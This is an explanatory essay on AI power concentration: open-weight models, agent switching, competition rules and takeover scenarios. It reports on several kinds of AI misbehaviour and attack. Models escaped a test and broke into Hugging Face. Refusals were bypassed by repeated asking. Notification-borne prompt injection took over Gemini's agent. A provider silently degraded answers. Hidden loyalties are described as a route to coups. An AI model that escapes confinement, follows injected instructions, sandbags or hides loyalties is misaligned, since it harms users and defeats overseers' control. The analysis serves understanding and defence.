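Open-weight models are a possible alternative for people who trust none of the large providers. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 within hours because customers could reach it only through Anthropic and its partners. If thousands of people had downloaded the weights, nobody could have switched the model off for all of them.

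### What a published model guarantees

In July 2026, technology companies made the case for open weights in a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The copy on Microsoft's website lists more than 270 signatories. They argue that organisations able to run a model themselves need not fear being locked in to one provider, and that open weights increase competition among cloud companies, chip makers and application developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that an open model also gives users a base that its developer can't change or withdraw.

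The developer of an open-weight model can't raise the price of a copy that someone already has. Where the licence allows it, several companies can rent out the same model, so a customer who dislikes one host can move to another. The instructions and tests the customer's engineers wrote for the model should still work, so switching hosts takes much less effort than leaving a closed provider.

Many signatories, including Nvidia, also stand to gain commercially. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first 25 signatories. OpenAI signed soon afterwards, according to Fortune (2026), and so did Google.

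In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski is more concerned with who gets to develop the best models. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need the approval of a few companies. His example is an Anthropic policy, since reversed, under which its models could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. He doesn't want openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons with its own computing power, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies, but expects it to have less money than the largest AI developers.

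### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in as few as 5% of the simulations that represent uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months.

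For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That was higher than the 150.0 GPT-5 scored in August 2025, but lower than the 153.5 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored that November. On the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release.

To measure the gap in hacking skills, AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks on their own. In one 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests and the networks had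 no active defenders. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

Other researchers have found similar gaps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for Epoch AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), compares release dates using an index of general ability.

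| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
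| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |

A single-day figure for the gap depends partly on the day chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3, the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over five months.

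These estimates may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, warns that standard tests use simple set-ups, whereas programmers use models inside tools that the models were trained to work with, so the gap in practice could be larger or smaller.

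### Whether a few months matter

The tenant who wants to know whether her rent increase is lawful would hardly notice a lag of a few months. If the best closed model could answer her question reliably half a year ago, a good open one probably can now. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk used the closed models of November 2025 as its standard for "good enough" and judged that open models had reached it by April 2026, or July at the latest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

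In a contest for power, an older model has to compete with the other side's current one. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Mozilla based this on the length of task that models can complete, which it found doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The leader could then handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)), and the same lag would mean a larger advantage if progress sped up.

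Mozilla also calculated that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems doubtful, because some of the open models' progress may come from training on closed models' answers, which gets harder once the open models catch up.

Even a small difference between models could decide a contest if only one of them can break into a system. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warns that its earlier results don't predict whether open models will match them. Computing power also matters, because a side with a hundred times as many chips can run about a hundred times as many copies of the same model.

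### What it takes to run one

The memory a model needs, in gigabytes, is roughly its parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with one trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each therefore needs about 500 gigabytes. At the same precision, a good home computer with 32 gigabytes could hold at most 64 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer in practice because it needs memory for other things.

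The best open models are even larger. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so it must have roughly three trillion parameters. Tom's Hardware reports that running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses 64 or more. Mozilla concluded that most people who have a copy can't run it. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on the index Mozilla used, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below.

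An organisation can spread the cost of a server over many users. If a suitable server costs $500,000 and lasts four years, that is $125,000 a year before electricity and staff, or $125 for each of 1,000 employees. A hospital or a city government could afford such a server, but a household could not, so most people who want a leading open model have to rent it from a company that hosts it.

| Where the model runs | Approximate lag behind the best closed model | Who could still cut off access |
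|---|---|---|
| On a host's computers | Three to seven months | The host, its cloud company or a government |
| On an organisation's own cluster | The same | A government, by forbidding its use |
| On a personal computer | Up to a year | Almost nobody |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on home graphics cards caught up with frontier models within a year. People who want to depend on no one else therefore give up considerably more capability than the usual estimates of the open-weight lag suggest.

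Renting still offers some protection, because no host controls the model, but many hosts depend on the same clouds as closed providers.

### Who uses open models and who makes them

In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese. Yet closed providers received 96% of spending on OpenRouter models between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The periods differ, but open models' lower prices could also explain much of the contrast. If open models handled half of the text at a tenth of the price, they would earn only about 9% of the revenue.

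Open models can put significant pressure on closed providers even if they earn only a small share of revenue. If a customer moves $1,000 of work from a closed model to an open one that costs $100, the closed provider loses $1,000 in revenue, while the open model earns only $100. But OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, so its figures probably overstate how many organisations would do this.

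@IT reports that Chinese models rose from 4.5% of companies' use on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. RedMonk found that nearly all of the largest and most capable open models were Chinese, though Nvidia's Nemotron was an exception. Western companies have since released more open models. The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, and Amazon released Ergo in December.

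A model's country of origin matters politically. In July 2026 the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, after accusing Chinese firms of improperly copying American ones. A ban wouldn't erase the Chinese models companies already had, but law-abiding hosting providers and hospitals would have to stop using them.

A developer that publishes one model can keep the next one closed or restrict its use. Meta published its Llama models for years and then kept Muse Spark closed. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a stricter licence than Kimi K2. Alibaba lets anyone use a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max commercially but restricts commercial use of the full model. Licence restrictions like these can stop independent hosts from offering a model, which removes an important benefit of publishing it.

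RedMonk also found that developers were waiting longer to publish weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. Open models are expensive to make and earn little directly. Nvidia can recover the cost by selling chips, and Alibaba by attracting customers to its cloud, but start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have less income from other businesses to cover it. Chinese state funds support several of these start-ups, which helps sustain the supply of open models but makes it depend on government policy.

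If every developer stopped publishing model weights, people could keep using and adapting the models they already had. After two years, on Mozilla's estimates for closed models, the leading model could handle tasks about 36 times as long as the last open model could. Old copies would still be useful for tasks such as reading leases, but they would be a poor defence against someone with the newest model.

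### Decentralised networks

Some developers hope to avoid depending on large companies by combining computers that belong to many owners. Such a network could run open models and train new ones.

Training normally requires very fast connections because the chips exchange corrections to the model after every step. If a model has 10 billion parameters and each correction takes 32 bits, one exchange is 40 gigabytes. Sending that over a one-gigabit internet connection takes more than five minutes, while a training step may take only seconds.

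Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained a model of this size, INTELLECT-1, in 2024 using computers on three continents. Each site trained its own copy for 100 steps before the sites averaged their changes. The sites also sent each change in 8 bits instead of 32. Together, these measures cut the traffic 400-fold.

Running a large model across the internet is also slow. If ten home computers each hold a tenth of the model, every token of the answer has to pass through all ten in turn. With a delay of 50 milliseconds at each computer, a 500-token answer takes more than four minutes.

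A network that lets strangers join has to pay them and check their work. Bittensor, one of the best-known networks, does this with its own cryptocurrency. Each of its subnets has a particular task, such as training a model or answering requests. Miners do the work and validators score it. Validators who hold or attract more of the currency have more influence over the scores, which determine how the network divides newly created coins. In a typical subnet, 41% goes to miners, 41% to validators and their backers, and 18% to the subnet's owner.

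In 2026 a group on Bittensor trained Covenant-72B, one of the largest models that strangers have trained together over the internet. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, or about 4.8 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B, eight times as many as for INTELLECT-1. But Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took about 12 times as many as Covenant-72B, and that GPT-5 took nearly 140 times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

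Prime Intellect went back to conventional methods for a later model, INTELLECT-3, which it made in 2025 by further training an open model from Z.ai on a cluster of 512 chips. Decentralised networks therefore currently depend on the same developers as other users of open models do to offer anything close to the frontier.

Decentralised networks may not stay decentralised. A participant's income rises in proportion to the computing power it contributes, but its costs rise more slowly, because large operators get cheaper electricity and equipment. Suppose each machine earns $10 a day. A household spends $9 a day on its one machine, and a company spends $7 on each of its 10,000. The company makes three times as much profit per machine, so it can expand faster. If competition pushes earnings down to $8, the household loses money and has to stop, while the company still makes a profit.

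Bitcoin has developed much like this. Its miners combine their machines in pools, and five or fewer pools dominated throughout 2014 to 2024. In October 2024, three pools had more than half of the mining power. Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network, relies on deposits of coins instead of mining machines, but by 2024 the two largest services controlled about 46% of those deposits.

Mining pools have less power than these shares suggest, because members own their machines and can switch pools easily. When the pool GHash.io approached half of Bitcoin's mining power in 2014, some of its members left. Their exit limited concentration because they took away machines that gave the pool its power. Someone who only asks a chatbot questions supplies no machines to the provider, so leaving doesn't reduce the provider's computing power in the same way.

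A small group may also control the software that runs the network. In July 2024, after thieves stole coins from Bittensor users, the foundation behind the network halted all transactions. It acted to protect users, but a government could try to order a halt for other reasons.

### The danger of wide release

The main objection to open weights is that criminals can download them too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that powerful open models are harder to control because developers can't revoke or update them after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Safeguards offer little protection, since anyone with the weights can remove them. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

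In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. The attacks covered six releases of Firefox and cost roughly $1,000 each.

The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry real risks, but say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also argue that closed models can fail or be stolen, and that relying on a few of them for the best AI creates single points of failure. An incident in July 2026 gives their case some support. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. @IT reports that Hugging Face asked closed models for help, but their safeguards made them refuse, so it used a GLM model instead.

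Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks the case for open models as a defence is overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Hugging Face employs many AI specialists, so its success is weak evidence of how a hospital would cope. Defence also does not require publishing every model, because a developer can give selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But then the developer decides who counts as a defender, which is the kind of power Konwinski objects to.

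Developers could reduce the danger by publishing weights only after defenders have had time to prepare. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. But such delays mean that anyone who wants to leave the large providers has to wait longer for an open model to switch to, while the closed models keep improving.

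## Personal agents and the rules meant to keep switching possible

Most of the evidence on how readily people change AI providers is about chatbots. Besides answering questions, a personal agent acts for its user across her accounts, for example by buying, booking or writing messages. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all released agents for ordinary consumers. Some competition specialists expect these agents to be much harder to leave than chatbots, and several governments have made rules that could make switching easier.

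### Why an agent may be harder to leave

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, makes this case in a November 2026 report called *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*. Max von Thun, who co-wrote the report, says in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that AI models have become interchangeable for most tasks, so developers need another way to keep customers. An agent learns in detail what its user likes. It uses her bank, calendar, email and social media accounts, and it may have partnerships with her favourite brands. Large companies also bundle agents with products people already use, as Google does with Android and Search, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office.

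Memory and connected accounts are what economists call switching costs. Deals with merchants add a network effect that ordinary chatbots mostly lack, because an agent with more users attracts more merchants, which makes it more useful to the next user.

Shops may need protection as much as users do. Suppose a shop makes $20 on each order before commission and gets a third of its orders through one agent. If those customers would otherwise buy elsewhere, the shop is better off paying any commission below $20 than losing them. Users have little reason to switch agents over the commission, since they may never see it.

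George Colville, who also worked on the report, expects political power to follow. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026), he argues that if people use a company's agent to read news and reach essential services, the company could influence what they believe and threaten to cut them off. He lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around each company's assistant. Some steer users to the company's own services or share data with the assistant, but the list also has a category for products that do neither. The totals therefore show how many products each company could use to promote its agent, not how many already keep people from leaving.

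Colville accepts that the dangers are smaller while users can easily change agents, and von Thun says the market is still competitive. These agents have been on sale for only a few months, which is too short a time to learn how long people keep them. An agent could even make switching easier, since people use agents for chores such as copying files and filling in forms.

### What a user can take with her

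Suppose the tenant who asked about her rent increase has used ChatGPT for a year and wants to move to Claude. OpenAI lets her download her past conversations. Anthropic's import tool gives her a prompt to paste into ChatGPT. ChatGPT writes out what it has saved about her, and she pastes the answer into Claude. How much of the rest she can move depends on what she used ChatGPT for.

| What she has built up | What moves | What she loses or has to redo |
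|---|---|---|
| Past conversations | A file of the text | Claude may not draw on the file unless she gives it the relevant parts |
| Remembered facts and preferences | A written summary | Anything the summary leaves out |
| Documents such as her lease | Copies | Their place in earlier conversations |
| Access to her email, calendar and bank | Nothing | She grants each permission again and withdraws the old ones |
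| Unfinished tasks, such as a dispute with her landlord | Her own notes | She explains the situation again |
| Discounts the old agent had arranged | Nothing, unless the new agent has the same partners | The discounts |
| Knowing which answers to distrust | Some general caution | She learns the new assistant's weaknesses |

The summary comes from the assistant she is leaving, and she can't easily tell whether it is complete. EU data protection law gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of the data they have provided. European regulators take this to cover what a person typed, but not what a company inferred from it. Much of an agent's value may lie in such inferences, for example that she will pay more to avoid a morning flight.

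Even a partial transfer can help a lot. Suppose her old agent saves her four hours a month, and a new one saves two at first but improves steadily to four over six months. Compared with keeping the old agent, she loses an average of one hour a month, or six hours in all. If imported memories let the new agent start at three hours and improve at the same rate, it catches up in three months and she loses only an hour and a half. Closing half of the initial gap therefore reduces the lost time by three-quarters.

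### Memory as a source of power

Stored memory may also give a provider an advantage over people who don't want to leave. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, note that two people who deal with each other both forget most of what they said. This makes it easier to forgive and to change, and neither person can use the whole past against the other. An AI service can store, search and combine every conversation, while its user remembers fragments. Dorri and Zwick call this imbalance memory power asymmetry, and say it exists even if the company never exploits it.

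In one of their examples, a user disputes a decision such as a refused loan. The company quotes old conversations as evidence, and she has no comparable record. An exported copy would let her check what the company claimed she had said, even if she stayed with it. Portability can therefore help users challenge a company as well as leave it.

Dorri and Zwick offer a set of propositions for others to test:

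- The asymmetry matters more in long relationships with high stakes, and when one agent covers several parts of a person's life.
- It does more harm to people who have little digital skill, doubt their own memory, or are ill or short of money.
- People feel less watched, and censor themselves less, if they can see and delete what the system remembers.
- Society suffers less where the law protects data and enforces portability and deletion.

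The propositions come from earlier research on memory, power and consumers, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. Someone could test the third by showing randomly chosen users a page of the agent's memories, then comparing what they and other users are willing to discuss with the agent. The propositions also suggest that leaving a provider has a limited effect, since the provider still has its records of the user unless it deletes them.

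### Moving data under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which also requires choice screens for browsers, is the most ambitious law on switching. It applies to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has designated as important gateways. The companies that own these services, known as gatekeepers, must let people transfer their data and authorise other companies to receive it. This data includes people's Google search and Amazon purchase histories.

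In April 2026 the Commission listed seven gatekeepers with 23 services. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, and none of the services was an AI assistant. The tenant could therefore use the act to give a new agent her years of Amazon purchase history, but not to transfer the memories ChatGPT had saved about her.

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) reports that more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, have built the new portability tools into their products, and that rival messaging services can now exchange messages with WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger users. But the Commission enforces the law it is reviewing, and the number of companies using the tools doesn't show how many people left a provider because of them. The Commission also found that many people and small firms don't know what the act lets them do. A study it paid for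 found limited demand for connecting social networks with one another.

Lawyers disagree about how well the act covers agents. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI* finds several duties that would help. The owner of an operating system must let users remove a pre-installed agent that isn't essential and give rival agents the same access to the device as its own agent gets. If the Commission designated the owner's agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine, the owner would also have to show a choice screen. Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, doubts that the act applies to all agents, because their business models differ from those of the services it was written for.

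Critics with very different views worry that the act will date quickly. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* warns that rules not designed specifically for AI could soon become outdated, and the Open Markets Institute accused the Commission of failing to adapt them. The Commission thinks the act can stay as it is, but plans to assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants.

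### Opening Android to rival agents

The European Commission's most direct attempt to help rival agents is an order it gave Google on July 16, 2026. About 60% of European mobile users have Android devices. They can install another assistant, but Gemini can do things that the other can't, such as respond to a spoken command when the screen is off or operate other apps in the background. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), Google must open 11 features to rivals free of charge. A rival agent could then read the tenant's shopping list, open the supermarket's app and order each item while she did something else.

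Google must make most of the changes by August 1, 2027. It has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own spoken commands at once, which would make multihoming easier. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services.

The order leaves some obstacles in place. Phone makers may still choose the default assistant and charge for that position, so people who never reconsider the default will keep the one they are given. The list of features also leaves out the information Gemini has accumulated about its user, so although the order makes rivals more capable on the same phone, someone who leaves Gemini still has to teach the new agent about herself.

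Google may require certification before an assistant uses five of the more sensitive features, including operating other apps. According to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026), independent bodies can issue certificates that Google can't revoke. But Google writes the terms of the programme and decides which bodies qualify, within limits set by the Commission. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this for restoring some of the discretion that an earlier draft took from Google. Users can still let an uncertified assistant use these features on their own phones.

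Under a separate order, Google must start sharing anonymised search data in January 2027 with rival search engines and with chatbots that search the web, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Recipients need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and the data will be at least a week old. In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, Bing barely gained any users when it received Google's data, which suggests that sharing data will do little by itself to change what people use.

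Google has appealed both orders to the EU's General Court, as Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* (2026) reports. The law firm Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) adds that Google has asked for interim relief, which could delay the changes while the case continues. Nobody can measure the effect on Android users until rivals have the new access.

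### Objections to the order

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the Android order would threaten security by giving outside apps powerful permissions. The danger is real because an attacker can hide instructions in text that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. The Hacker News reported that the security company SafeBreach took control of one of Gemini's agents by hiding instructions in a notification. Google had fixed the weakness by November 2025. Under the order, other companies' agents could read notifications too, and some of those companies may be slower to fix such problems.

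But SafeBreach took over Google's own agent, so keeping rivals out would not have prevented the attack. The Commission also added the certification scheme after Google complained about the draft. It is still unclear whether Google can write a test that excludes careless developers but not good competitors.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with equal access. To match Gemini, a rival may need access to the user's microphone, camera, screen and location, sometimes continuously. Google can't require certification for access to this data, though the user must consent. More choice therefore means more companies can ask for intimate information. Von Thun, who favours interoperability, also wants a ban on invasive surveillance. He mentions that Meta's former security chief called the company's Muse agent an "insane" privacy risk.

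A company that has to share a feature may also invest less in it or not offer it at all. Apple left its new Siri AI out of the EU when it launched iOS 27. According to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026), Apple said the act would force it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device", and that regulators had rejected its safer alternative. The Commission replied that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU standards and had asked for a blanket exemption. Google instead launched Gemini on Android first and dealt with the regulators afterwards.

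Apple's decision left Europeans with one fewer assistant, at least for a time. This resembles the openness trap in Xu and colleagues' model, where a rule that frees customers to leave later can make them worse off at first. But one product is weak evidence of how the rule affects investment in general, and Apple had an interest in making the rule look harmful.

### Cloud contracts and default contracts

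Other rules apply to companies further along the supply chain. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch. A provider can require no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days after that. From January 12, 2027, providers can't charge for switching.

There is little evidence of the effect so far. The British finding that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year gives a baseline, but fees were only one obstacle to switching, and the act can't create spare capacity at another cloud. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the Digital Markets Act.

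The most relevant rule in the United States comes from a court. After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in September 2025 that the company could no longer make exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google also can't require phone makers to install Gemini to get its app store. It may still pay to be the default, but Mehta later limited default contracts to one year.

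This remedy depends more on phone makers than on users. A manufacturer can install a second assistant alongside Gemini, and rivals can bid against Google each year to be the default. In Turkey, Google lost search share when Huawei, which had a similar freedom, chose Yandex. But few AI developers can afford to outbid Google, and a manufacturer may choose the company that pays most over the one its customers would prefer.

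American courts have continued to prefer rules about conduct to breaking up companies. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange. Instead, she ordered Google to let publishers export their data so that they could switch more easily, and appointed monitors for six years.

### Connecting with or without permission

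Developers can remove some barriers to switching without waiting for a law. In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared way for AI systems to connect to outside tools such as calendars and databases. OpenAI and Google later adopted it. If six agents each needed a separate connection to 100 services, developers would need to build 600 connections. With a shared protocol, they need only one for each agent and one for each service, or 106 in total. This makes it much easier for a small new agent to reach the same tools as a large one.

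But the protocol is voluntary, and a service that supports it can still refuse a particular agent. The protocol also doesn't transfer a user's memories. Perplexity makes an AI browser called Comet that can shop for its users. Amazon has sued over it, arguing that it puts customers' data at risk. A newsletter from the Open Markets Institute warns that agents could succeed because of their connections with large platforms rather than their quality. It notes that when the United States and Europe opened their telephone markets, the established companies had to connect competitors on equal terms. Amazon could have a similar duty to all agents, with a neutral body setting the security standards.

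Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, goes further in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*. He supports building products that work with a service even when its owner objects. An agent can do this by reading the screen and imitating taps, without a special connection from the service. The EU's Android order would give rival agents a tool for doing this, though apps will be able to hide sensitive screens from it.

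Buterin also supports mandatory diffusion, government policies that make companies spread their technology and know-how more widely. One example is a ban on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. This could limit a leading company's power even if no user switched, because rivals would learn how to build something comparable. Extending these policies to the weights of the most capable models would carry the same danger as open release. Neither proposal has been tested directly in AI. Both would also leave the company that made the product with less control, and some companies would respond by investing less.

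### Equal treatment for companies that rent models

Consumers' choice of applications depends on whether application makers can get access to a model on fair terms. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a report from Vanderbilt University, recommends a duty of neutrality for developers that sell access to their models. It compares this duty with net neutrality, the rule that a broadband company should treat the websites and services it carries alike. A model developer could still offer its own application but would have to serve competing ones without favouritism.

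Ramzanali and Wheeler's proposal to ban discrimination, published by the Brookings Institution, has the same aim. Neither proposal is law. In the Windsurf and Cursor cases, developers withdrew models from companies connected with their rivals, but those cases don't show how a duty to supply such companies would work in practice. A developer would presumably need an exception for customers that break its rules or copy its model. OpenAI gave that kind of reason for leaving Cursor, so a regulator would have to decide whether such reasons were genuine.

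A neutrality rule would also not affect government orders, so it would not have prevented the suspension of Fable 5 or the order telling federal agencies to stop using Claude.

### Investigations as of December 2026

Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that regulators in Europe and the United States are investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI supply chain. The European case closest to von Thun's concerns began in December 2025, when the Commission started investigating a Meta policy that prohibits providers of AI assistants from communicating with people through WhatsApp. The following April, the Commission sent Meta new charges and considered ordering it to let those providers back onto WhatsApp while the investigation continued. Another EU investigation covers Google's use of online content for AI.

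The Commission has shown that it will punish Google under the Digital Markets Act. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting how app developers could direct customers to other places to buy (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The fines did not concern Google's conduct in AI.

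France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reviewed AI agents in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026) reports that the authority found OpenAI, Anthropic and Google controlled more than 84% of the sector, and warned of risks from agents that shop for people. The three companies also had 91% of chatbot website visits in Similarweb's figures for September. Neither number measures how easily customers can switch among the three.

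In November, Turkey's competition authority announced an investigation of Google's AI search features. Daily Sabah's *Turkish competition body probes Google over AI features in search* (2026) reports that the authority had looked at whether these features shut out AI chat assistants as well as whether they harm news publishers. The authority ordered interim measures under which publishers should be able to refuse to have their work used in AI answers without losing their place in Google's other services.

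The Legal 500 reports that a new US lawsuit accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. But a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, so the case could affect whether companies dare to agree on safety limits that none of them would keep on its own.

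## Scenarios in which control does not depend on customers

Rules that make switching easier can restrain a provider only if it needs its users. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin described a form of power that does not depend on users. He said the Russian authorities have let protests go ahead, then used cameras and facial recognition to identify participants, some of whom get a knock on the door at two in the morning days, weeks or months later. Those people were never customers of the software's supplier, so they could not put pressure on it by switching to a competitor.

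Surveillance like this still needs police officers to make arrests. Some researchers worry that AI could someday do that work too, along with most of the other work that companies and armies depend on. No country has been in that position, so researchers write scenarios, which are invented accounts of how events could unfold.

### What a scenario can show

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile first published by 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional company called Apex AI. In 2029 its AI becomes as good as human scientists at AI research. Each system then helps build a better one, so capabilities rise very quickly in what is known as an intelligence explosion. Competitors are only months behind. Afraid of losing to China, the US government merges American AI development into a secret project under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and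 supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another developer, Paradox AI, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035, the two companies' systems draft most of the council's proposals and control what information reaches its other members.

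People in this story can still choose among assistants, mostly weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's models. Their choice doesn't limit Apex's power, which comes from its seats and from the council's reliance on its systems. If the story is possible, being able to switch to a rival is not always enough to limit power. But the story can't show how often switching would fail to do so, and Hadshar calls the story very stylised.

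A detailed story also tends to feel more probable than it is. If it needs six steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about a 12% chance of happening. Other sequences could lead to the same result, so the total risk is higher, but nobody knows how many there are. Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people working on the problem, at a handful of organisations, so similarities between their scenarios are weak evidence that the scenarios are right.

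Forecasts of the technology are uncertain too. Hadshar cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI.

Scenarios are useful for identifying what someone would need to gain power and who could refuse to provide it. Hadshar describes three routes to power, which she thinks could reinforce one another. A small group could use AI to seize existing institutions, become rich enough to bypass them, or stop other people from understanding what was happening.

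### Seizing institutions

A coup can succeed with very few people if nobody organises to stop them. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, though. Anyone attempting one there would need many soldiers and officials to take part or stand aside, but an army of AI systems could remove that need.

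*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, describes three ways this danger could arise. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey them personally. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the government later installs. A few insiders could keep the strongest abilities in hacking, weapons design and planning to themselves. Hadshar's profile adds that a country or company with a large lead in hacking could take control of military systems that others had built.

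A system with a secret loyalty would pass its tests and do its normal work until the person it served needed it. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, although those models are basic and easy to detect. Auditors might find more advanced versions by studying the model's training data or inner workings, but they might fail if they lacked access or if the AI they used was much weaker than the one they were checking.

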